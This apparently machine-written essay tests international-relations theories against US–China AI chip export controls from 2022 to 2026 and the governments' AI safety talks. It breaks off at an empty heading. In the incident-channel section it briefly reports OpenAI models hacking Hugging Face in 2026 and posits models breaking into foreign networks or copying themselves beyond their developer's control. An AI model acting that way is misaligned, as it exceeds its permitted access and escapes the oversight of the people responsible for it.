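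Hindsight distorts the likelihoods. Once the incident channel exists, reasons for it come easily to mind, and an estimate of 0.3 rises to 0.6. A theory can also be loose enough to fit any result. A realist can say Washington is holding back a rival when it blocks chip sales, and keeping the rival dependent when it allows them. But the realist cannot claim a likelihood of 0.9 for each, because blocking and allowing exclude each other and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. A realist who expects either has to divide the total, say 0.5 and 0.5, and the evidence will then favour any theory that assigned 0.9 to what happened. Institutionalists can likewise call any failed body too weak, and those who explain policy by domestic politics can almost always find a coalition that favoured it.

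The political scientist John Vasquez examined realism's record at book length, asking whether the tradition was "progressive" or "degenerating", terms that come from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. A research programme is progressive if scholars' revisions to it predict something new, and degenerating if the revisions only accommodate facts that have already contradicted it.

### The end of the Cold War

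The discipline has already had one large argument about judging its theories by prediction. Hardly any of its leading scholars foresaw that the Cold War would end when it did, or so peacefully. The historian John Lewis Gaddis treated this as a failure of the field's whole approach in *International Relations Theory and the End of the Cold War* (1992). International Affairs at LSE's *Understanding the End of the Cold War* summarises the charge that scholars had clung to a deterministic model of science while the natural sciences were coming to accept unpredictability.

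Some of the replies put the blame elsewhere. According to International Affairs at LSE, Ted Hopf thought the theories mattered less than the sociology of the discipline, which had kept scholars from asking the right questions. Michael Cox, in *Why did we get the end of the Cold War wrong?*, looks instead at the Western specialists who studied the Soviet system. If they misread the country, then even scholars with a sound theory were working from bad information. Forecasts about AI could have the same problem, because outsiders know little about what the leading laboratories can do or what the two governments say in private. A wrong forecast may come from a bad theory or from bad information, so researchers should record the information they used along with the forecast.

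A second group of replies questioned whether theories have to predict single events. Many theories describe tendencies, such as what rivals usually do, which allow exceptions. Wohlforth (1998), in *Reality Check*, notes that most social scientists would expect theory to miss such a complex outcome, and that the causes of the Second World War may have nothing in common with the causes of war in general. He compares the problem to meteorology, where scientists do not discard a model because it missed a storm, but do study the storm closely, both to choose between competing models and to learn how far ahead anyone can forecast.

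This defence is sound, but the theories can still be tested, because a tendency implies a probability. If one theory had implied a 5% chance that the Cold War would end peacefully and another 20%, the event would favour the second by four to one, which is useful evidence but far from enough to reject the first. The defence also makes testing harder, because testing a theory that predicts only averages takes many cases, and AI has produced few.

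James Lee Ray and Bruce Russett answered Gaddis in 1996 with a conditional forecast. Research on the "democratic peace", the finding that democracies rarely fight each other, implied that tensions would fall if the Soviet Union became more democratic. Wohlforth calls this the only claim of predictive success by theorists of international relations. Many other people had predicted a Soviet collapse, or an end to the Cold War through a real war. Wohlforth, Ray and Russett agree that the forecast has to be right about the cause as well as the outcome. Even after a successful prediction, then, the researcher needs process tracing to check whether democratisation caused the fall in tensions. The same would apply to a forecast that Washington and Beijing would set up an AI channel after a frightening accident. If the two governments agreed on it because their leaders wanted something to announce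 at a summit, the forecast would have been right about the outcome but wrong about the cause.

By 1998 many new Cold War documents had come out, but Wohlforth found that they could not advance the debate because scholars rarely said what evidence their arguments implied. He urged scholars to do so before the next archives opened. In *No one loves a realist explanation*, Wohlforth (2011) concluded that realist explanations had held up against the new evidence, although almost everyone writing on the subject dismissed them. He was assessing his own work, so his conclusion calls for some caution. His 1998 advice applies directly to AI. The records of the Trump–Xi talks are still secret, so scholars have time to write down what they expect to find in them.

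### Simulating the missing cases

Language models might supply more cases, since there are so few real ones. In *GPS-BENCH*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) built a system in which models play governments, companies and other interested parties responding to a policy. One study covers the American chip controls of October 2022 and has 13 actors, including the American and Chinese governments, Nvidia, Chinese chip foundries, TSMC, the European Union and India. Each actor has a documented history, a set of objectives and a list of red lines.

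In the first exercise, the actors argued for ten rounds but changed position in only 1 of 370 moves with one model and 13 of 390 with another. Their positions followed commercial interest more than nationality, since chip firms and AI laboratories on both sides wanted looser thresholds. In the second exercise, the actors could commit to joint projects. Over six rounds they formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese actors. Two rival blocs emerged, one around secure Western supply and the other around Chinese self-reliance. When the researchers required every actor to include a rival partner, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. Their deals, such as a jointly verified class of weaker chips that China could buy, excluded the most advanced chips.

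Le and colleagues do not count the 77 coalitions as 77 confirmations of realism. They describe the contrast between the two runs as "a property of the instruction", although their appendix is less careful and reads the division as the actors' preference. The coalitions all come from one setup, with the same cast and instructions, so counting them separately repeats the independence mistake on a larger scale. The red lines are also a problem, because if a researcher writes into China's brief what China will not accept, the refusal that follows partly reflects the researcher's own assumption.

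The study's models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, had also learned from text about the events they were simulating. Their training data run to about 2024, so they probably include two years of news about how governments and firms reacted to the controls, and very likely some of the commentary by realists. Le and colleagues checked other models for this kind of leakage with six questions about outcomes from 2023 onwards. A GPT-3.5 model with a stated cutoff of September 2021 answered four correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all six. A small Qwen model answered only one correctly but reproduced later events well in another test, so a poor score does not prove that a model has no information about what happened. Simulating 2022 with such a model 77 times may produce intelligent answers, but they all concern a single case. A model trained only on text from before October 2022 could make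 a real forecast, but it would still be a forecast of that same case.

Interaction also did not make the system's predictions more accurate than a single model's. In a test of whether policies would help or harm particular actors, a single model that saw the whole situation scored 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Separate actors scored 0.65 working alone and 0.70 after three rounds of communication. Simulations of this kind may still be useful for suggesting bargains that nobody had considered, which a researcher can then look for in the real record. They can also produce forecasts with specific dates. Le and colleagues have set aside 68 predictions about pending measures to score after the current US Congress adjourns on 3 January 2027.

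## Chip export controls as a test of relative-gains realism

Chip controls should be the easiest case for relative-gains realism. Only the United States and China are near the front of AI, they are military rivals, and a chip that earns Nvidia money may also help China catch up. In the notes to *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco reasons that a theory gains most from succeeding where it seemed likely to fail, so realists should test theirs on trade between rich countries, and institutionalists on military dealings between East and West. Since October 2022, Washington has at times withheld chips from China and at times allowed their sale. By Grieco's standard, the restrictions add little support for realism, while the sales count a good deal against it.

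### Grieco's formula and its critics

Grieco wrote the theory as a formula for what a deal is worth to a state:

**U = V − k(W − V)**

V is the state's own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. If k is zero, the state cares only about its own gain. As k rises, a larger gain for the rival reduces the deal's value to the state by more. Grieco holds that k is always above zero, even between allies.

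If a chip sale gives the United States a gain of 1 and China a gain of 3, its value to the United States is 1 − 2k, so the sale is worthwhile only if k is below 0.5. Doubling both gains does not change this threshold, which depends only on the ratio of China's gain to the US gain.

Grieco writes that a state will refuse any deal that benefits its partner more, but the formula allows some of these deals. *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) gives the example of a state that would gain 25 from a deal while its partner gained 60. If k is 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − (0.7 × 35), or 0.5, and the state accepts it. Lieshout also objects that Grieco ignores the status quo. A state facing destruction will join an alliance even if its ally benefits far more, and a state satisfied with the status quo may refuse a deal even if it would gain more than its partner.

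Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that relative gains hinder cooperation between two states but argues that they matter much less among several. Suppose there are four equal states, two of which make the deal above while the other two gain nothing. The state that gains 1 has three rivals, whose average gain is also 1. If it compares itself with the average rival, it has not fallen behind, so it would accept the deal whatever its k. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal answered with a further proof that did not need them. Snidal's argument does little to weaken the realist account of direct sales from the United States to China, since only two states compete seriously at the frontier. It matters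 more for sales to third countries, which can buy from Huawei if Washington turns them away.

In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) models states' sensitivity to relative gains as a result of the constraints they face, above all the cost of fighting. If that cost is low enough for war to be a real option, a gap in gains is dangerous because a rival may use its larger gain to attack. A state can safely let its rival gain more if war would ruin both sides. A political scientist's blog post, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), concludes that the degree of concern about relative gains itself needs explaining. It also criticises realists for using anarchy, which never changes, to explain behaviour that does. Anarchy did not change between April 2025, when Washington stopped sales of one Nvidia chip, and December, when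 it approved sales of a better one.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

Under American chip controls, an exporter needs a licence from the Commerce Department to ship a listed chip. The department refuses nearly all applications under a "presumption of denial", but may approve some under case-by-case review.

| Date | Decision | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First large controls | Restrict China's access to high-end AI chips, chipmaking tools and the parts for such tools |
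| 17 October 2023 | Update, in force from 17 November | Covers 22 countries under American arms embargoes, plus Macau, and companies based there wherever they operate |
| 13 January 2025 | Diffusion rule | Sorts the world into three groups of countries; most duties due to start on 15 May |
| 16 January 2025 | Due-diligence rule | Chip factories must presume that certain advanced chips fall under the controls |
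| April 2025 | H20 ban | Stops sales to China of a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules |
| 13 May 2025 | Diffusion rule dropped | Commerce announces that it will not enforce the rule |
| July 2025 | H20 reversal | Commerce promises licences for the H20 |
| 8 December 2025 | H200 approval | Trump says Nvidia may sell China a stronger chip |
| 15 January 2026 | H200 rule | Case-by-case review, with limits on performance and volume |
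| 19 November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Restricts chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies |

The sharpest policy reversal involved the H20. According to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), Nvidia earned $12 billion to $15 billion from the chip in China in 2024, and Chinese technology companies rushed to buy more after DeepSeek's success in January 2025. The ban in April forced Nvidia to write off $5.5 billion. Three months later Commerce reversed the ban, and in August Trump defended the reversal by calling the chip "obsolete". In December he approved the H200, which is more capable than the H20 but less capable than Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell line.

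The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, set the terms for the H200 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau reviews exports case by case for chips that score below 21,000 on "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic, and that move less than 6,500 gigabytes a second to and from memory. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number of units shipped to customers in the United States. Exporters must certify that the sales will not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before shipment.

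One stated aim of the rule is that the buyer's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". This is close to the concern for rank that Grieco attributes to states, but it is only straw-in-the-wind evidence. Officials have to justify export controls on grounds such as national security, and would probably have written something similar if the real motive had been Nvidia's profits or a trade deal. The rule also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations abroad, which is awkward for realism. The same company might get a licence to install H200s in Shanghai but not in Malaysia, and fear of Chinese computing power does not explain that difference, since the company gains the power either way.

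The November 2026 rule covers chips that Chinese companies cannot import but may be able to use over the internet by renting them in data centres in other countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, or a group of linked ones, that provides companies based in China or another embargoed country with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is roughly 570 chips at the top of the range that the January rule allows. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. It formally removed most of the diffusion rule, which Commerce had stopped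 enforcing eighteen months earlier.

### A sensitivity that moves with every decision

If an H20 sale brings the United States 1 and China 3, as in the example, the ban in April 2025 implies that k was above 0.5, and the promise of licences in July implies that it had fallen below 0.5. Assuming the gains in each case were in about the same ratio, k must have stayed below 0.5 in December for the H200 and risen above it again by November 2026 for rented chips.

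A realist may reply, fairly in principle, that the gains changed while k stayed the same. With k at 0.6, the original deal is worth −0.2 and the government refuses it. If officials then decide that China would gain only 2.6, perhaps because Huawei can supply more of what Chinese companies need, the deal is worth 0.04 and the government accepts. A government close to indifference can therefore reverse its decision after a small change in its estimates. The American gain could also have grown, since Trump said in December that the government would take 25% of the proceeds from H200 sales.

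The reply explains some decisions better than others. DeepSeek's models gave officials a good reason to raise their estimate of what the H20 was worth to China, so the April ban is consistent with a constant k. The July reversal is harder to explain, because it concerned the same chip and the same buyer three months later. To explain the H200 decision, a realist needs a reason why China would gain relatively little from a stronger chip, and evidence that officials believed it before they decided.

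If k can be set to whatever value each decision requires, no evidence can count against the theory. Four decisions to allow or restrict can form 16 different sequences, and the formula can produce all of them. The theory then gives no reason to expect the actual sequence more than any other, so each gets a probability of about 6%. Fixing k and the gains makes the theory testable, but it then gets two of the four decisions wrong. A k above 0.5 wrongly predicts restriction in July and December 2025, and a k below 0.5 wrongly predicts permission in April 2025 and November 2026.

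Realism explains which chips China may buy better than it explains when China may buy them. Washington kept its most advanced chips from China through all of these reversals. A constant k can account for this if China gains more, relative to the United States, from the best chips than from older ones. With k at 0.4, for example, the United States would approve any sale in which China gained less than 3.5 times as much as the United States, and refuse the rest. Something other than a constant k has to explain why the line between permitted and banned chips kept moving.

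### Lobbying, bargaining and doubts about the controls

Lobbying by chip companies is consistent with the relaxations of 2025. The industry protested against the diffusion rule before Commerce dropped it, but so did several allied governments. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump in July 2025, days before the H20 reversal. But Nvidia had failed to prevent the April restrictions on the H20, which cost it $5.5 billion, and the January 2026 rule gave American customers priority over its Chinese ones.

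The November 2026 rule came days after Huang resigned following scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. Given the timing, Nvidia's influence may have been at a low point, but the scandal probably affected when the rule appeared more than whether it did. The House had already passed a bill on remote access, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* describes the measure as long awaited.

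If the controls were bargaining counters, Washington should have loosened them in return for Chinese concessions. The evidence for this is fairly direct in July 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the H20 decision to a deal on rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed from China. In another case, after the trade truce of 30 October, the government suspended its 30 September rule on the affiliates of restricted companies from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). The truce may also have slowed enforcement. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports Trump's suggestion that Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

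Bargaining explains the H200 less well. Brookings reports that, according to the US trade representative, chip controls were not a major topic when Trump and Xi met in May 2026. Offering a chip that Beijing does not want is also unlikely to win many concessions. The remote-access rule is ambiguous evidence. Commerce issued it on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi. The timing could have been an attempt to gain leverage, or it could mean that nobody was treating the controls as part of the talks.

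A government might also relax controls because it no longer believes they work, which lowers W in the formula. If China can get the computing power anyway, a legal sale adds little to what it has. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argues that the controls are futile, using the example of the Chinese company Tencent, which said it had trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. Tencent had also named restricted chips, the A100 and H100, in connection with other models. To check whether code alone could reveal the hardware, Gupta and colleagues examined Tencent's training scripts. The scripts used software that runs only on Nvidia chips, a number format that older Nvidia chips lack, and a networking feature that Nvidia reserves for data centres. Only a few modern data-centre chips fit all three.

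The method identifies the type of chip but not how many Tencent had or how it got them. Tencent may have bought some legally before October 2022, since Chinese companies stockpiled chips when they saw restrictions coming. Other companies buy chips through subsidiaries or on the black market, or rent them. A good model trained on weaker chips doesn't prove that the controls failed, because stronger chips might have let the company produce it sooner or make a better one. Brookings attributes the gap of several months between Chinese and American models to a shortage of computing power. The H20 evidence also gave Washington a reason to tighten controls, since it showed that a permitted chip was good enough to be worth banning.

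Nobody has established how much computing power China obtains by getting around the export controls. Brookings considers the reported evasion marginal. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed and says some of the chips may have gone to China. Nvidia earned about that much from the H20 in China in 2024, so evasion involving even a modest share of the deals would be hard to call marginal. But Megaspeed also rents out chips in Southeast Asia, which the rules largely allowed at the time, and the total does not separate smuggling from renting.

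No single explanation covers the whole sequence. Fear of China's gains explains the lasting ban on the best chips and the April 2025 decision. Bargaining, probably helped by Nvidia's lobbying, better explains the July reversal and the autumn truce. The evidence doesn't settle why Trump approved exports of the H200.

### Why Beijing refused the H200

The United States approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but according to Brookings, none of the chips had been sold by mid-May 2026 because the Chinese authorities would not let the companies buy them. The authorities had also told companies not to buy the H20 after the July reversal, citing security concerns. These cases deserve a separate test because the buyer's side refused the trade, not the seller's.

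On the earlier numbers, China's refusal contradicts the formula. China's own gain is now V, which is 3, and the American gain is W, which is 1. The deal is therefore worth 3 − k(1 − 3), or 3 + 2k, to China, which is positive for every k above zero. China should accept more eagerly the more it cares about relative gains. Lieshout's point about the status quo fits the case better, since China may have preferred to keep developing its own chips even over a deal that favoured it.

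A realist can rescue the theory by counting gains over a longer period. Brookings describes the American aim as getting Chinese companies "hooked" on Nvidia, so that China would neglect its own chips and stay behind. If both governments expected this to work, and estimated the long-run gain at 3 for the United States and 1 for China, then Washington should offer the chips whatever its k, and Beijing should refuse them if its k is above 0.5. The realist can then explain both the approval and the refusal with the same estimates.

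The November 2026 rule is difficult to explain this way. Companies that rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia also depend on American technology, and Washington can cut them off more easily than companies that own the hardware. A government pursuing dependence should have welcomed the renting. If the realist counts long-run gains for the H200 and short-run gains for rented chips, the time period becomes one more thing the realist can adjust to fit each decision.

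The other explanations for the refusal overlap, but they have different implications.

Autonomy means not relying on a foreign supplier for something essential, however well that supplier behaves. If China wanted autonomy, it would accept weaker chips as long as they were Chinese. DeepSeek has adapted its V4 model to Huawei's processors, which fits that motive, although American restrictions would have pushed the company in the same direction.

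The infant-industry explanation is that Chinese chipmakers need a protected market until they can compete. Brookings compares chips to payment cards. China kept Visa and Mastercard out of its domestic market in the early 2000s while its own network, UnionPay, developed. China lost a case at the World Trade Organization in 2012, but Mastercard did not process a domestic payment there until 2024. If chips follow this pattern, Beijing will open the market once Huawei no longer needs protection.

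Chinese distrust is a response to American conduct. A company that builds its systems around the H200 could suddenly lose its supply, as happened with the H20. On this account, Beijing would accept the chips if Washington could credibly promise to keep selling them.

The timing of China's refusals supports the distrust explanation. Before the April ban, Beijing let Chinese companies buy hundreds of thousands of H20s, although Huawei needed protection at least as much then as it did later. The refusals began after Washington had banned the chip and then reversed the ban. But Huawei was improving over the same months, and a government may wait to protect an industry until it has something to sell. None of the three accounts easily explains reports that companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba kept renting American chips abroad. Beijing may have minded dependence less when the hardware was not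 part of its own infrastructure, or it may have found renting harder to control.

These motives are inferences from China's actions, as no Chinese records of the decision are public. The remote-access rule may provide better evidence. If Chinese companies lose their rented chips and Beijing then lets them import H200s, immediate need will have outweighed Beijing's concern for autonomy and for its own chipmakers. If Beijing still refuses, the long-term explanations become more credible, though distrust will remain a possible reason, since Washington will have just cut off another source of supply.

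### Allies and Congress

The controls produced some cooperation, though not with China. Japan restricted exports of 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands added limits on ASML's machines that September. Both governments changed what their companies could sell after American requests, and no summit declaration has had as clear an effect. But they may have acted out of shared fear of China or under American pressure.

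The United States had the means to pressure its allies. It claims authority over some foreign goods made with American technology, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) widened that claim. According to ABC News, a bill in the Senate would compel allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. Its sponsors evidently do not expect the allies to go as far voluntarily. Hegemonic stability theory can explain this pressure at least as well as realism can, if it allows the dominant state to impose burdens on its partners as well as bear them itself.

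Third countries raise the problem that Snidal identified. The diffusion rule put most of the world in a middle group and limited how many chips each country in it could buy. Brookings cites a warning from the analyst Timothy B. Lee that these countries would turn to China for chips. The United States would then lose customers to China, so a restriction meant to protect the American lead could reduce it.

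Congress has generally wanted tighter controls than the president. Republican congressman Brian Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025. It would let Congress review and block licences for advanced chips bound for China, much as it can with arms sales. A House committee approved it in January 2026, and in November ABC News listed a proposal for congressional review among the bills before the Senate. The executive branch was divided too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) unusually announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just criticised Commerce for acting late on Megaspeed.

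The United States may therefore not have a single k in the formula. Legislators, the Treasury and Commerce can fear China's gain from the same sale to different degrees, and policy will change when control of the decision passes from one to another. Anyone applying the theory would then need to specify whose fear determines policy, which is a question about domestic politics.

### Measuring k independently

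A researcher could avoid this problem by measuring k from something other than chip policy, before looking at the decisions. In his notes, Grieco compares k with the "defense coefficient" in Lewis Richardson's model of arms races, which represents how strongly a state believes it must match increases in its rival's weapons. A researcher could start by estimating this coefficient from how much American military plans grow in response to Chinese ones. Military budgets change slowly, so the estimate would probably have been almost flat between April and July 2025, and a flat k could not have caused the H20 reversal.

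Following Powell's model, researchers could measure the danger of war directly by asking specialists every three months how likely a war over Taiwan is and what it would cost each side. Alternatively, coders could rate the fear of China in official threat assessments, with every reference to chips removed so that they cannot infer the fear from the policy. Separate ratings for Congress, the White House and the main departments would show whether the state has one k or several.

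V and W need the same treatment. Nvidia's sales forecasts give a rough figure for part of the American gain, and estimates of Huawei's output help show what China would have had without the sale. The researcher would use decisions up to the end of 2025 to find the threshold at which Washington restricts a chip, then use that same threshold to predict later decisions. If measured fear fell before the relaxations and rose before the restrictions, the theory would have passed a demanding test. If fear stayed level while policy alternated between relaxation and restriction, realism would fail to explain the timing.

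There is still time to make such a prediction for the remote-access rule. The 90-day period for existing data centres ends on 17 February 2027, when it should start to become clear how many licences Commerce is willing to grant.

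## Talks between the United States and China during a technology contest

While Washington was restricting China's access to chips, it was also talking to Beijing about the risks of AI. Since 2023 the two governments have announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, and made several statements about keeping humans in control. They have not published any limit on what either side's models may do. Most theories can explain that outcome, so testing them requires knowing exactly what the governments agreed to and whether their accounts match.

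### From Geneva to South Korea, 2023–2025

AI first appeared on the agenda of the American and Chinese presidents in 2023, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). Biden and Xi met in California that November, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, and agreed that their officials would discuss AI risk.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House and the State Department sent the American team, and China's foreign ministry led the Chinese one. The two sides issued separate statements rather than a joint one. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on their AI industry. Bucknall and colleagues mention plans for further rounds, but none took place before Biden left office.

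Biden and Xi met for the last time in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the presidents had affirmed the need for humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar declaration in 2022, so what was new was China's agreement. Bucknall and colleagues describe the two countries as also agreeing to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which goes further than the statement the governments published. Under that statement, a military could still let AI sift radar data and recommend a strike, as long as a person made the decision.

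Trump and Xi met once in 2025, in South Korea on 30 October. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese commitments on fentanyl, rare earths and retaliation against American chipmakers. China's summary mentioned AI only as a promising area for cooperation, along with others such as telecom fraud and infectious diseases. The meeting produced a trade truce but no announced measure on AI risk.

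### The three meetings of 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists results ranging from 200 Boeing aircraft to poultry imports, but none on AI. According to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026), the presidents discussed AI guardrails but signed nothing. They did set up two standing bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment.

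The AI talks resumed through the trade negotiators. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during a round of economic consultations in New York on 20 September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The negotiators left chip export controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), although Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) lists looser controls among Xi's main requests that week.

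On the morning of 24 September, before he received Xi at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026) gives a warmer Chinese account of the meeting, in which Trump stresses the importance of continuing a dialogue on AI.

Both governments then announced an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Their texts are nearly the same, but the White House said the presidents had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) uses "AI" throughout. The difference matters mainly as a reason for caution about claims that only one government makes. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* reports that in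 May the White House had also announced agreements on Iran and North Korea that Chinese statements did not affirm. China has made such claims too. Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi told reporters the presidents had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", but his ministry's list contains no such promise.

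The governments also want different things from the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the talks must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Two days after the announcement, China's foreign ministry described the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

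On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced its rule on foreign data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

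The Shenzhen accounts differ more than the September ones. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on guardrails but doesn't specify them. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither agreement. It attributes to Xi alone a call for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

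Bessent's wording also shifted during the interview. He first spoke of "any military decisions" and later said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The later version would let a drone choose its own targets once a person had started the operation. The Shenzhen understanding covers more than nuclear weapons, but it is weaker in form than the Lima statement, which both governments put in writing.

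### Whether the 2026 dialogue was the first

Some reports call the September talks the first AI dialogue between the two countries. Roytburg reports that the claim comes from China's commerce ministry. It is wrong if it means the first between the two governments, because their officials had met in Geneva 28 months earlier. The headline of V³ News' *China and the United States hold first AI dialogue* adds "under trade consultation channel", which is accurate. Diplomats and security officials ran the 2024 talks, while a finance minister and a vice-premier in charge of trade ran the 2026 talks. Neither government has described the new dialogue as a continuation of the old one.

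The Geneva talks lapsed and the governments had to start again, which counts somewhat against institutionalism, since Keohane argues that international regimes are easier to maintain than to create. An institutionalist can fairly answer that a single meeting is hardly an institution. Two very different American presidents also discussed AI risk with Xi, which suggests that the shared interest outlasted the forum.

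### What each theory predicts

A strict version of relative-gains realism predicts that neither government will accept a limit on its models. It is consistent with talks and with hotlines that reveal little.

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, limit its scope and violence if it came, and reduce the cost of preparing for it. Such cooperation need not reduce the number of weapons. Each side is in danger if the other wrongly believes an attack is coming, so each gains when its enemy is better informed. The theory therefore predicts that rivals will agree on measures against accidents while they continue to compete.

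The same reasoning applies fairly easily to AI. Suppose a Chinese company's model breaks into an American power company's network during a test. Washington might take this for an attack by the Chinese government, and both governments would benefit if Beijing could quickly explain what had happened. In one such accident, Roytburg notes, OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. But Beijing could also describe a deliberate attack as an accident, so a warning is useful only if it contains details that the other side can check.

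Bucknall and colleagues give a Cold War example of the same logic. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental Soviet launch would have endangered Americans, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

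Institutionalism predicts that repeated meetings will add rules and information. Conditions have been favourable in 2026, with three meetings so far and a fourth due in Miami in mid-December. Bessent called the meetings "historic in their frequency" (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026).

The theory of arms control fits the outcome slightly better than the other theories do. The one new mechanism concerns accidents, and it followed a summer of incidents with AI models. The governments also kept it separate from the contest over chips. Washington announced new restrictions days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still met Trump. Realism would also predict the restrictions and the lack of limits on models, but it gives less reason to expect a channel that might expose a country's failures. Institutionalism fits worst so far. The meetings added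 a dialogue and a channel but no published rules, and there seems to be no public report that the dialogue's scheduled November exchange took place.

### The incident channel and the 1963 hotline

The comparison with the Cold War hotline makes the AI channel seem more substantial than it is. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments signed a memorandum on a direct teleprinter link on 20 June 1963, and it opened on 30 August. The memorandum specified the cable route, a backup radio circuit and the equipment at each end, and operators tested the line every hour.

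The United States and the Soviet Union first used the hotline in a crisis in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship by mistake, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were heading to the ship only to investigate. His message addressed the kind of misunderstanding that Schelling and Halperin had in mind. Schelling was among those who had proposed a hotline, so its creation is not a wholly independent success for the theory.

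The hotline took 71 days from signature to operation. By the first week of December 2026, the AI channel was about that old, and neither government seems to have announced that it is working. As of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

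Three additions would make the channel more than symbolic. The first is a named office on each side, with staff on duty and authority to reply. A line is of little use if nobody answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from Washington after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The American office would also need companies to report incidents to it promptly, because it cannot pass on what they have not disclosed.

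The AI channel also needs a definition of an incident, because it exists specifically for incidents. The hotline did not need one, because the leaders could use it for any emergency. Washington and Moscow agreed only in 1971 to notify each other at once of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. A definition for AI might cover a model that breaks into another country's networks, or one that copies itself beyond its developer's control.

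A public record of the channel's use would be the best evidence. The governments may want to keep the content of an alert secret, but they could publish the dates of tests and the number of alerts each year. Without such a record, outsiders can't tell whether the channel is unused or working out of public view.

### Why talks about talks prove little

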